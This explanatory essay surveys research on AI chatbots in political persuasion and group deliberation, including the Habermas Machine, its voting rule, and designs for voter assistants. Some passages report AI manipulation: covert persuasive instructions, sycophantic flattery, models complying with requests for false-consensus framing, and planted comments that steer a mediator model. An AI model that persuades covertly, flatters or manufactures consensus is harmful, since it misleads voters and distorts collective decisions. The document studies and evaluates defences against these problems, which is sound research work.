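A voter's own contribution to the conversation matters too. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) summarises a paper for the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in which Geoff Tomaino and S. Jung tested whether people behave differently when they think their partner is a machine. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some that they were talking to an AI chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant. In fact, a language model wrote all the replies, instructed to argue against whatever the person had first said.

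People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were more persuaded. They expressed less disagreement, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino explains that arguing makes people retrieve reasons for what they already believe, which strengthens the belief. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many described its position as fixed by its programming, so people apparently saw little point in arguing with it.

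Three changes to the experiment support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that it could be persuaded, and when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. It disappeared when participants received a single message they couldn't answer. The summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it doesn't show how much of a chatbot's influence they could explain.

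Arguing less can help or hurt deliberation. Someone who listens to the case for a reading specialist without immediately defending their vote may be more open-minded than someone who answers every point with "yes, but". But if voters seldom ask a chatbot whether the existing budget covers the post, they lose their best chance of discovering that it does.

The participants were right that the AI's position was fixed, since its instructions were to oppose theirs. In Habermas's terms, they had identified a strategic actor. But they stopped arguing instead of becoming more suspicious. An operator could encourage more argument by telling users that the chatbot can change its mind. That would be a lie for a campaign chatbot that has to argue for a yes. It would be better to instruct an explanatory chatbot to accept sound objections, and then tell users that it does.

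Arguing with a language model doesn't always help. MIT Sloan describes a study in which Boston Consulting Group consultants challenged a model's suggestions for a business case. As they pushed harder, the model produced more forceful defenses of its original answer. This is the opposite of the sycophancy seen in other experiments, but it is no more useful for checking whether an answer is right.

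Other studies disagree about whether calling a persuader an AI makes it more effective. In research by Tormala and Lu, people were more receptive to opposing messages when told that AI had written them (Stanford University, 2025). They considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuasion. This doesn't fully agree with Tomaino's finding that the advantage disappears with one-way messages, so people may have more than one reason for being less wary of AI.

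*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) also found that people who believed their opponent in a debate was an AI moved further towards its position (p = 0.03). But the researchers didn't assign those beliefs, and agreeing with an opponent may have made people more likely to guess that it was an AI.

Two experiments that did assign the label suggest otherwise. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had a model argue against the false or unsupported beliefs of 955 people, and found no significant difference between describing it as an AI tool and as a human expert. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, participants considered a chatbot less neutral and more threatening to their freedom when it was labelled as an AI. The researchers found no evidence that the label changed how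 much people argued back, and in the small difference they measured, people argued more with the chatbot labelled as an AI.

Differences in the topic and in the human partner the AI was compared with may explain the disagreement. People might enjoy debating exercise routines with a stranger but see no more point in arguing about vaccines with an expert than with a machine. What they think of the particular AI also matters. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that ChatGPT was less effective at correcting misconceptions about economics when people believed it was politically biased. Telling voters that a chatbot belongs to the Yes campaign may therefore protect them better than telling them it is a machine.

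Tomaino's explanation may also apply to the contest between AI and elite debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down, participants rated it 7.5 points more humanlike. If people argue more with a partner who seems human, the AI could have lost some of its advantage for that reason and not because it gave less information. Ratings of argument strength and learning fell by more, however, so the missing information is more likely to be the main cause. Researchers could get a clearer answer by telling every participant at the start that they were talking to a machine, then varying only the length and speed of its replies.

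### From the laboratory to everyday influence

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that persuasive chatbots pose to democracies. In these experiments, researchers pay people to have a conversation and then measure its effect. In ordinary life, someone who isn't interested in a school tax may never have that conversation. Simon similarly argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 by traditional methods, a saving too small to transform campaigning.

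Laboratory experiments also tend to measure opinions within minutes of a conversation. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Effect immediately afterwards, in points | Effect at follow-up, in points |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| People | 7.3 | 0.4 |

The AI's remaining effect was statistically significant, which is hard to explain if participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, but the AI's lead had still shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

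There is little evidence yet that repeated conversations make an effect last, though they might. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) reports that people's convictions tended to stay near their starting point even after repeated exposure to AI-generated arguments. Covert persuasion also showed no sign of building up from week to week during the eight-week experiment.

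Many consequential conversations can start without a natural opening, because voters can ask a chatbot for advice and campaigns can text voters. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. Their own experiments also used typed conversations, so the results may be a fair guide to what happens when a voter replies, but they are little help in predicting how many voters will reply.

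It matters less that a conversation's effect on opinion fades when the decision is soon. Someone who consults a voter guide the evening before an election will vote while most of the effect remains. Even if the effect disappears by the following summer, it could still decide whether a town raises a tax, and the town can't easily reverse the vote when people's opinions return to where they were.

Small average effects can also be worth pursuing. Velez and colleagues compare their covert effect with that of campaign advertisements on how favourably people view candidates, which is also small, yet campaigns still buy the advertisements. A company that already runs a popular chatbot could add a covert instruction for almost nothing, though the experiment gives little reason to expect much in return.

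The criticism of laboratory experiments is therefore strongest for unsolicited arguments inserted into everyday use, where the field experiment found hardly any effect. It is much weaker for people who go to a chatbot with a political question. The July test on social media comes closest to this, but the researchers assigned the topic and paid people to discuss it. Researchers could study people who ask on their own initiative by recruiting voters as they open a guide and randomly giving them a balanced or a one-sided version. Doing this before a real vote could change the result, so they might use a non-binding question and tell participants afterwards what the guide had left out.

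## Systems that help groups find common ground

A voter who has thought through the school tax with a chatbot still has to settle it with neighbours who disagree. Several research teams have built systems to help, usually by collecting people's views and drafting text they might all accept. The best known is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in Britain.

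The machine works like a caucus mediator, who meets each party privately and then proposes terms. Unlike a campaign chatbot, it doesn't promote a side on the tax. Its goal is to produce a statement that the group will endorse, and critics doubt that pursuing this goal counts as supporting deliberation.

### From private opinions to a group statement

In the experiments, groups of about five people spent roughly an hour on three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements. Each question went through these steps:

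1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion, usually with reasons. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model used all the opinions to write 16 candidate statements.
3. A smaller model predicted how each person would rank the candidates, based on that person's opinion.
4. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings and picked a winner. The machine repeated steps 2 to 4 to give the group several statements to consider.
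5. The participants ranked those statements themselves, and the same voting rule picked the group's favourite.
6. Each person privately wrote a critique of the favourite.
7. The machine used the critiques to draft revised statements, and the participants ranked these too. Finally, they chose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

The researchers made both models by post-training versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model that newer models have since replaced. They trained the 70-billion-parameter drafting model on group statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the 1.4-billion-parameter predicting model on earlier participants' rankings.

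### How the simulated election picks a winner

Suppose five residents are discussing the school tax and the machine has drafted three statements. Statement A supports a 10 percent rise to hire a permanent reading specialist. Statement B supports a 5 percent rise for a two-year trial. Statement C opposes any rise and asks the school to pay for the post from its existing budget. The predicted rankings are:

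| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A | B | C |
| Two | C | B | A |
| One | B | A | C |

If only first choices counted, A and C would tie and B would come last. A run-off that eliminates the statement with the fewest first choices would drop B and pass its supporter's vote to A, which would then beat C by 3 to 2.

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs. Suppose two people rank statement A first, one ranks B first and two rank C first, and the supporters of A and C all rank B second. B beats A by 3 to 2, because C's two supporters and B's one supporter prefer B to A. B also beats C by 3 to 2. The Schulze method always picks a statement that beats every rival if there is one, so B wins.

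Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Suppose that, of seven residents, three rank the statements A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. The Schulze method resolves such cycles by comparing chains of victories, measuring each chain by the winner's votes in its closest victory. The chain from A to C through B has a strength of five, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of four. A's direct victory over B has a strength of five, while the chain from B to A through C has a strength of four. A wins because it has a stronger chain to each of the other statements than they have back to A.

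The Schulze method has another advantage when a language model writes the candidates. Some of the 16 drafts may be nearly identical, and the method prevents them from splitting the vote and letting a less popular statement win.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. Reviewing the results in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the machine's success in winning endorsement to the simulated election, which combines the predicted rankings with the voting rule. They add that the small predicting model outperformed a much larger and newer model without special training for the task. Size and general ability therefore mattered less here than post-training for a particular purpose, combined with a voting rule that anyone can inspect.

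### What happened in the experiments

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. The mediators were trained and could earn a generous bonus for writing the statement that the group preferred, but they weren't professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, and this difference remained after the researchers adjusted for length (about 126 words for the machine's statements and 105 for the humans'). Outside raters considered the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but there was no significant difference in their ratings of whether the two sets of statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

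The critiques seem to have improved the statements. In the three main sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so in another experiment people wrote critiques but the machine used them for only some of the new statements. People ranked the statements that used their critiques higher.

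The groups also became less divided. The researchers scored agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group on the smaller side of a question from the percentage on the larger side. A group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60, and an evenly split group scores 0. The average score rose by about 8 points. In a group of five, one person moving from the smaller side to the larger raises the score by 40, so the average rise equals one such move in every five discussions. In one of the main sets, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

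Agreement did not increase in 75 other groups, whose members read and rated one another's opinions but saw no group statement. This suggests that drafting a common statement helped more than learning what others thought, although the researchers recruited those groups separately, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomised one. The statement may not have to come from a machine, since groups seemed to converge about as much when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

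A mediator could reduce division by ignoring the minority. To check for this, the researchers converted each opinion and statement into numbers that represent its meaning, and placed it on a line from disagreement to agreement. They used these positions to estimate how much weight each statement gave to the minority's opinions. In divided groups, minorities made up 29 percent of members on average. Their opinions received a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques gave minorities more influence than their share of the group.

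This is reassuring, but it only concerns which side a statement leans towards. A statement could move towards opposing the school tax without mentioning that some pensioners can't afford it, which might be the minority's main reason. People's own opinions also moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 percent.

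The researchers came closest to a real civic setting with an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, whom they selected to represent the British population. It met for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions. Agreement within groups increased about as much as before, and on five questions the assembly as a whole showed some sign of moving in one direction. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, for example, while opinion on Brexit didn't change.

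The assembly heard no experts and set aside no time for establishing facts. The researchers acknowledge that the machine doesn't check facts either. If all five residents wrongly believed that the school had no money to spare, the machine could produce a clear and popular statement based on that mistake.

### Agreement among people who never talk

Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the Habermas Machine has a basic defect because its participants never speak to one another. They write twice and evaluate twice, always alone, and cannot defend their views or question anyone else's. Deliberation is supposed to help people work out what they want by giving and hearing reasons, but Palomo Hernández argues that the machine takes the preferences they bring and searches for the text that best satisfies the group. If a mother wrote about watching her son struggle to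 read, her neighbours would see her account only as part of a summary and could not ask her about it.

Privacy also has advantages, because people may be more honest when their neighbours aren't watching. In surveys, most participants felt that they had influenced the result, and hardly any felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. They can respond to the group through their critiques, though not to each other. But Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation does little to build trust or empathy, and that a policy may be harder to carry out without that trust and empathy. As with a chatbot, the town could use a session to prepare for a meeting where residents talk to each other, but not to replace the meeting.

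Palomo Hernández also thinks the Habermas Machine is misnamed. The DeepMind researchers attribute to Habermas the idea that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. According to Palomo Hernández, Habermas required only that people be open to reaching agreement, and in 2022 Habermas described consensus as "unattainable". A discussion can go well and end with everyone understanding why they disagree. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, likewise questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe is concerned that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating with each other.

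This criticism is about the machine's goal, which its operators could change. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that they could instruct it to highlight disagreement. Even the original version can write that the group agrees on one point and differs on another. But the simulated election still selects for endorsement, so a candid account of a deadlock will reach the group only if the model that predicts residents' rankings places it above a statement that overstates their agreement.

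### Vague statements and mistaken predictions

Chatbots trained on user approval flatter people, but a system rewarded for endorsements from people who disagree with each other would lose one side's votes by flattering the other. The greater risk is that it will produce statements with very little content. Almost anyone could endorse "We value both children's reading and careful spending", but the town council couldn't use it to decide what to do.

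The voting rule can't prevent this. In the school-tax example, B was a specific compromise. If B had instead been the sentence about reading and careful spending, the residents might have ranked the three statements in the same order, and B would still have won.

Outside raters judged the machine's statements more informative than the human mediators', which is evidence against the worry about blandness, at least in groups of five. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the same method might produce short, bland statements in much larger groups. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, combining the tables' statements ten at a time, and then combining the ten results. People could inspect the statements at every stage. However, if one resident at each table had the same objection, all 100 tables might leave it out as one person's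 concern, and nobody at the later stages would learn that 100 people shared it.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports a related experiment in which groups containing AI agents could converge strongly on more abstract, less informative expressions, and people resisted AI-generated wording less when this happened. The agents were group members, not mediators, so the result gives only indirect reason for concern about the Habermas Machine. An operator could test a winning statement for vagueness by asking several residents what it would require the town to do. If their answers differed, the group would not have agreed on a policy.

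The machine can also predict people's preferences incorrectly. Suppose the predicting model ranks the statements C, A, B for one of C's supporters, whose true ranking is C, B, A. Then A beats both B and C by 3 to 2. This one error replaces the group's best compromise with the statement that this resident likes least.

The residents' votes offer some protection, because the machine shows them several statements and they can reject any of them. They can also use their critiques to ask for a trial period. But they can't vote for a draft they never see. Tessler and colleagues warn that the predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words. They suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings. This would make the simulated election much easier to trust and would take each person only a few minutes.

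Even an accurate prediction of endorsement doesn't show why someone endorses a statement. A resident might endorse it because a neighbour's argument convinced them, because they accept it as a fair record of a disagreement, or because they want to finish the session. Participants reported that their view had moved closer to the group's after 30 percent of discussions and had not changed after 60 percent. Asking people to explain the best argument on the other side, before and after the session, would give a better idea of whether they had agreed for reasons they understood.

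### Who could tilt the result

Whoever runs a mediation system makes choices that can decide its result. In the school-tax example, with the same five rankings, B wins under the Schulze method, A wins in a run-off, and A and C tie if only first choices count. All three rules treat the residents equally, but an operator who knew roughly how they would vote could choose the rule most likely to produce the result the operator wanted.

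The operator may also choose the question. In the British experiments, a language model generated questions from examples written by the researchers, who then removed any questions likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández objects that this leaves the designers in control of what people can debate, but concedes that a group could use the same machine on its own questions. Palomo Hernández also criticises the system for adding up people's predicted satisfaction, which a 2022 version did, but the 2024 version compares rankings instead.

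A mediator can also tilt a discussion through its wording, even if nobody intends it to. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on contested subjects while preserving each writer's meaning. An automatic classifier then scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Google's Gemma 3 12B made posts more favourable on every subject in the main analysis except atheism, where it made them less favourable. Models from different companies shifted opinion in largely similar directions, perhaps because developers train them on much of the same text.

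Asking a model for its opinion does not reliably reveal these biases. The models' answers to direct questions about atheism were generally favourable, but the models tended to make other people's posts less favourable to it. Anyone auditing a mediator therefore needs to compare its output with what people wrote.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also used a mathematical model to show how small edits can add up. In the model, people repeatedly update their opinions by averaging their original view with the views they see from others, which the AI has slightly altered. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 and gives their original view a weight of 0.2. The AI moves each opinion one-tenth of the way towards 1, so a post at 0.5 appears as 0.55. Opinions stop changing at the value x for which:

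x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.1)

The solution is about 0.64. An edit that shifts a single post by 0.05 eventually shifts everyone's opinion by 0.14, nearly three times as much. Real people don't follow such a simple rule, but the calculation is some reason for caution about any system in which a model repeatedly rewrites the group's views.

Instructions can also introduce bias. The social media platform X has an "Explain this post" feature that uses the Grok model. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested Grok on posts about abortion, following the feature's published set-up, and found that the context it supplied agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice ones. They traced the difference to one guideline that X gives the model. An operator can remove a guideline much more easily than a bias that most available models share.

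A model that only summarises opinions may also underrepresent unusual ones. The 2025 benchmark *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* evaluated summaries by 18 models. For two of its questions, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions each and asked people whether they thought most Americans would disagree with them. The summaries represented those who said yes less well than the others, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for a question about tariffs and about 0.02 for one about how AI changes life. Dividing people at random instead produced a gap of at most 0.002. The scores came from an automatic judge that agreed only moderately with human raters, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The Habermas Machine's better treatment of minorities may be partly due to its critiques, which these summaries lacked, or to its much smaller groups.

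Participants can also try to tilt the result. In the school-tax vote, suppose A's two supporters expect B to win and dishonestly rank it last. C now beats B by 4 to 1, B still beats A by 3 to 2, and A still beats C by 3 to 2. The Schulze method then produces a tie between A and C, which A's supporters would prefer to certain defeat. The machine relies on people stating their views sincerely, and Tessler and colleagues call for research on what happens when they don't. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, studied a more direct attack, in which someone writes a comment designed to make the model amplify some views, suppress others or redirect the consensus. Gudiño-Rosero analysed how the success of such attacks varies with the balance of opinion and the attacker's rhetoric, and tested defences, including detection of the planted text.

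### Assisting citizens without deciding for them

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that AI should make deliberation easier while leaving the judgements to people. They propose that such systems preserve people's autonomy, encourage mutual respect, give everyone an equal chance to contribute, and support active citizenship instead of replacing it. A system could translate a resident's comment, ask questions that help someone examine their own view, or group thousands of comments by subject.

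Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that discovers consensus from AI that generates it. Pol.is, an online platform where people write short statements and vote on each other's, discovers consensus. For example, it can show that residents who disagree about a school tax agree with a neighbour's suggestion to hire a specialist for a trial period. The Habermas Machine generates statements that no resident wrote, and Enríquez and colleagues think that generating consensus this way risks replacing human deliberation.

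The distinction between discovered and generated statements is useful because a resident who wrote a statement can explain and defend it, while nobody can yet do that for a machine's new draft. But the distinction isn't sharp. A platform that chooses which of 5,000 human statements to display also shapes the result, and the Habermas Machine's participants can criticise or reject its drafts. Tessler and colleagues describe these drafts as proposals and say the system isn't meant to make binding policy. If people treat the drafts as proposals, a generated statement can serve the same purpose as a discovered one, but a busy council may mistake a popular draft for the public's decision.

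Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, examine four uses of language models: summarising public comments, combining opinions, representing people by predicting their preferences, and facilitating discussion. They conclude that society should keep models well away from formal democratic decision-making, but could use them to strengthen the informal public sphere, where people seek information, form groups and hold leaders to account.

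Their argument applies even to models that make no mistakes. Some parts of democracy, such as citizens taking part, are valuable in themselves, and a perfect prediction of how residents would vote isn't the same as letting them vote. People with conflicting interests also need a procedure they can all recognise as fair. Someone who loses a vote on the school tax can count the ballots, but can't easily check why a model predicted that a neighbour would prefer statement B.

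Enríquez and colleagues adopt this recommendation, and the two papers mostly agree about the extremes. A model may help a resident understand the budget but must not cast the resident's vote. They give less guidance on cases in between. A citizens' assembly is a formal body, but its conclusions are often only advice. If the assembly uses the Habermas Machine to draft a recommendation that its members then debate and vote on, the model influences a formal process without deciding anything. Whether that is acceptable seems to depend on how freely the members can change the draft.

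*Habermolt* (2026) goes much further by delegating deliberation to AI representatives. It does this because AI can process thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and return as a discussion develops. Delegation saves them that effort, but it also removes most of what Enríquez and colleagues value, because residents no longer hear their opponents' best objections themselves. Simulated discussions might help a town see which compromises to consider, but its residents would be no better prepared to judge them.

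### Live groups and working platforms

Groups whose members talk to each other are a harder test for AI. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,475 people in 281 live groups had to choose the best city for an imaginary sporting event. Each member had different information, so a group could identify the best city only by pooling it. Some groups had GPT-4o as a facilitator, while others had a human facilitator, a single message encouraging them to share information, or no help. GPT-4o got the least active members to engage more, and the groups shared more information. But neither the human nor the AI facilitators significantly improved the final decisions.

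AI can also widen the range of arguments in a discussion. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes an experiment in which groups of four or five people discussed the use of AI in healthcare for ten minutes. At set intervals, a bot added arguments that nobody had raised. This broadened the discussion even when participants knew that the bot was an AI, so such a system can be useful even when its use is disclosed. It also doesn't have to predict what anyone will endorse.

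Relaying an unpopular view is more delicate when some members have power over others. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment that put 96 people in South Korea into groups of three seniors and one junior. In some groups, an AI wrote its own counterarguments to the majority. In others, it passed on the junior member's views as its own messages. Across all conditions, including groups without AI, 80 percent of decisions matched what the seniors wanted.

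When the AI passed on the juniors' views, participation increased, but the juniors felt less safe and less satisfied. The seniors discounted the messages because they seemed to come from a machine, so the juniors saw the group ignore their own arguments. Anonymity can protect speakers, but apparently it can also remove the reason to take them seriously. When the AI made its own counterarguments instead, the atmosphere improved but the decisions didn't change. With only 24 groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on decisions.

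Evidence from platforms that people already use is encouraging but limited. Behrendt and colleagues tested a tool that recommends other people's comments to users of adhocracy+, a participation platform. According to Enríquez and colleagues, the tool increased participation and improved users' opinion of the discussion without making them feel less autonomous. Tessler and colleagues report that participants on Stanford's online deliberation platform rated discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as those with a human one. Participants in both were equally likely to say, for example, that the group had considered opposing arguments. The automated moderator mainly manages the conversation and makes sure everyone has a chance to speak, so its success is weak evidence about machines that write the group's conclusions.

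Some projects have already used language models to help set agendas. Lazar and Manuali describe the Recursive Public project, which built on vTaiwan, a scheme for bringing public opinion into Taiwanese politics. Participants used Pol.is to propose and vote on statements about AI policy, and a language model summarised and grouped their arguments. This produced a list of priorities, and the participants then discussed one of them in more depth. The project is close to what Enríquez and colleagues recommend, because the positions came from people and the process continued after the model had organised them.

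Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence shows AI tools can work in carefully designed settings, but not that they work reliably wherever people use them. A town considering such a system could randomly assign some groups to use it before a public meeting, then test whether their members understood the budget and their opponents' reasons better than members of the other groups did. The test would have to involve a real decision, because Tessler and colleagues still don't know whether people would take part in good faith when a decision depends on the result.

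## Designing personal assistants, and who sets their purpose

Most people who ask a chatbot about the school tax will do so alone, and fairly good evidence suggests that an ordinary assistant can inform them. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the general election of July 2024. They estimated that up to 13 percent of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their vote. In a separate experiment, 1,147 people rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. They then researched two of these subjects with either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral, all since superseded) and rated the statements again.

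Research made people believe the true statements more and the false ones less, and it worked about equally well with chatbots and search. In Luettgau and colleagues' statistical model, research improved beliefs by 0.26 units, and the difference between the tools could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 units in favour of search to 0.13 in favour of chatbots. Chatbot users finished about two minutes sooner. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, also found little overall difference between ChatGPT and Google in two American experiments.

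In another experiment with 1,711 people, GPT-4o improved political knowledge just as much when the researchers told it to be persuasive or sycophantic. The researchers chose at random which side the persuasive version would support, so pushes towards true statements and away from them could cancel out in the average. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with the large persuasion experiments.

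A voter who knows more facts still has to weigh them. Designers have proposed several ways for an assistant to help with that, but there is much less evidence for them.

### Expressing doubt

An assistant that always sounds certain gives voters little reason to look further. The usual remedy is for the assistant to state a confidence level with each claim. If the levels are accurate, about eight in ten of the claims marked as 80 percent certain will be true.

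Delacroix, in *Designing with Uncertainty*, argues that this deals only with epistemic uncertainty, a gap in knowledge that more information could fill, such as not knowing whether the school's budget covers a reading specialist. Hermeneutic uncertainty arises because people can legitimately interpret the same situation differently. Two residents who have read the same accounts might disagree about whether the tax is fair to pensioners, and it would make no sense for an assistant to call the tax 70 percent fair.

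For this second kind of doubt, Delacroix proposes "transitional conversational spaces", where people can try out half-formed thoughts before defending them in public. Unions, religious communities and civic associations have traditionally provided such spaces, while social media reward certainty. If a voter told the assistant that something about the tax bothered them, it might offer several ways of understanding the worry and leave the question open. Delacroix also proposes "ensemble interfaces", which show answers from several models trained on different data, without averaging them, so that users can see how values shape each answer. Communities could experiment with how the system expresses doubt and decide together what to keep.

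These proposals rest on argument alone, and Delacroix presents them as one direction worth exploring. The closest empirical evidence comes from *BallotBot*, in which Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot with access to the official guide to the November 2024 ballot measures and gave others a traditional digital guide. The chatbot's users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. But the chatbot differed from the guide in many ways, so the result doesn't show that expressing doubt helps.

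An assistant can also mislead by hedging. If it hedges about the school's budget, which anyone can look up, it makes a settled fact look like a matter of opinion. Hedging can also be a form of flattery, as it was in many of GPT-4o's conversations about feminism. With an ensemble, someone still has to choose the data for each model, and if the models learned from much the same text, a voter could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

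### Asking before answering

When an assistant only makes a recommendation, people tend to accept or reject it as a whole. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that asks for the user's opinion first. They tested it on predicting whether applicants would get into a graduate programme. Participants estimated how much each part of an application, such as grades or recommendation letters, helped or hurt the applicant's chances before seeing the AI's estimates. The system highlighted large disagreements for discussion, and both the participant and the AI could change their estimates.

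A language model handled the conversation, but the AI's estimates came from a separate model trained on admissions data. The system revised them with this formula:

new AI estimate = [(1 − U) × AI's estimate + S × person's estimate] ÷ (1 − U + S)

U is the AI's uncertainty, from 0 to 1, and S scores the strength of the person's argument. Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant's grades add 30 points to the chance of an offer, the person thinks they add 10, and U is 0.5. An argument that scores 0.5 moves the AI's estimate to 20, while one that scores 0.1 moves it only to about 27.

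An operator using this system could honestly tell people that arguing with it makes a difference. However, the formula can move the AI's estimate only towards the person's, so a mistaken person with a good-sounding argument will also shift it.

Ma and colleagues analysed valid responses from 153 US residents who had once been admitted to a graduate programme. Each person judged four difficult cases, on which the AI was right half the time. Forty-eight people used the new assistant and 54 worked alone. The other 51 made their own predictions, then saw the AI's predictions with explanations.

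| Measure | Discussion | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.8% | 52.4% |
| Wrong AI advice followed by a wrong decision | 47% | 65% |
| Right AI advice followed by a wrong decision | 32% | 29% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 23% | 51% |
| Trust in the AI, out of 7 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Median time per decision | 236 seconds | 33 seconds |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for right advice. The discussions also helped some people notice that the AI was biased. It added 11 percentage points to an applicant's chances for coming from the United States and subtracted 4 for coming from Asia. Of the 48 people who used the discussion system, 15 identified biases in the AI's opinions.

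The study doesn't show that discussion generally improves decisions. People who discussed the cases were not significantly more accurate than people who worked alone, and they were less satisfied. Distrusting an adviser who is wrong half the time does little harm, but the same distrust of a better adviser could be harmful. The discussion group also spent seven times as long on each decision as the explanation group, and the extra time may explain part of its advantage.

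The evidence from political conversations is less direct. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) analysed 397 conversations about social and political issues and found that users' engagement mattered more for learning than the model's explanations did. This is a reason for assistants to ask users questions, although people who engage more might learn more from any source. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of a prototype voting-advice chatbot generally reported understanding politics better, but such self-reports are a poor measure of learning.

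Questions can also steer people. Frantzi and colleagues' classification of GPT-4o's rhetorical techniques includes questions that assume a premise and lead the user to confirm it. "How much is a child's future worth to you?" would be an example from the Yes campaign. Asking for the voter's opinion also gives a sycophantic model something to agree with. Ma and colleagues avoided this problem for the AI's initial estimates, which didn't depend on what the person had said. An operator could get some of the same protection by having the assistant draft its summary of the evidence before asking which way the voter is leaning.

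### Presenting opposing reasons

An assistant that volunteers the other side's best reasons could give a voter some of what they would get from a neighbour who disagrees. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people with opposite leanings converged more when the chatbot gave them more opposing arguments. But users and operators often want a sharper message. Shah, Kartik and Karkar (2026) tested how requests for a sharper message affect the opposing reasons a model gives in *Capability Is Not Propensity*.

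Their test, DiffCoop-Civic, has ten invented local disputes, such as where to put a homeless shelter. Each affects four groups, and one side asks the model for help. In one version, the user wants a strong statement that openly acknowledges another group's main concern. In another, the user asks for the sharpest framing, with brief caveats and less space for the opposition. In a third, the user wants the statement to sound as if reasonable people already agree. A Claude model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on how much they enabled manipulation and how well they preserved dissent.

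All seven models got worse when the user asked for sharper framing with brief caveats. On average, manipulation rose by 1.17 points and preservation of dissent fell by 1.67. By a rough keyword count, the share of answers that mentioned all four groups fell from 83 to 41 percent. The models differed much more in how they handled the blatant request for a false consensus. Claude Haiku always refused or redirected it, while the small open models Qwen 7B and Gemma 4B mostly complied. A safety test that used only this request would therefore have missed that Claude Haiku got worse when asked for sharper framing.

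The researchers also tested a short system prompt called Pareto-Trace. It instructs the model to identify everyone affected, distinguish advocacy from manipulation, check for strategic omissions, keep opposing concerns in the answer and redirect manipulative requests towards legitimate help. With GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since superseded, the request for sharper framing had raised manipulation from 1.0 to 2.1 and lowered preservation of dissent from 5.0 to 3.2. Adding Pareto-Trace brought the scores to 1.3 and 4.4. Qwen 7B and Gemma 4B improved less.

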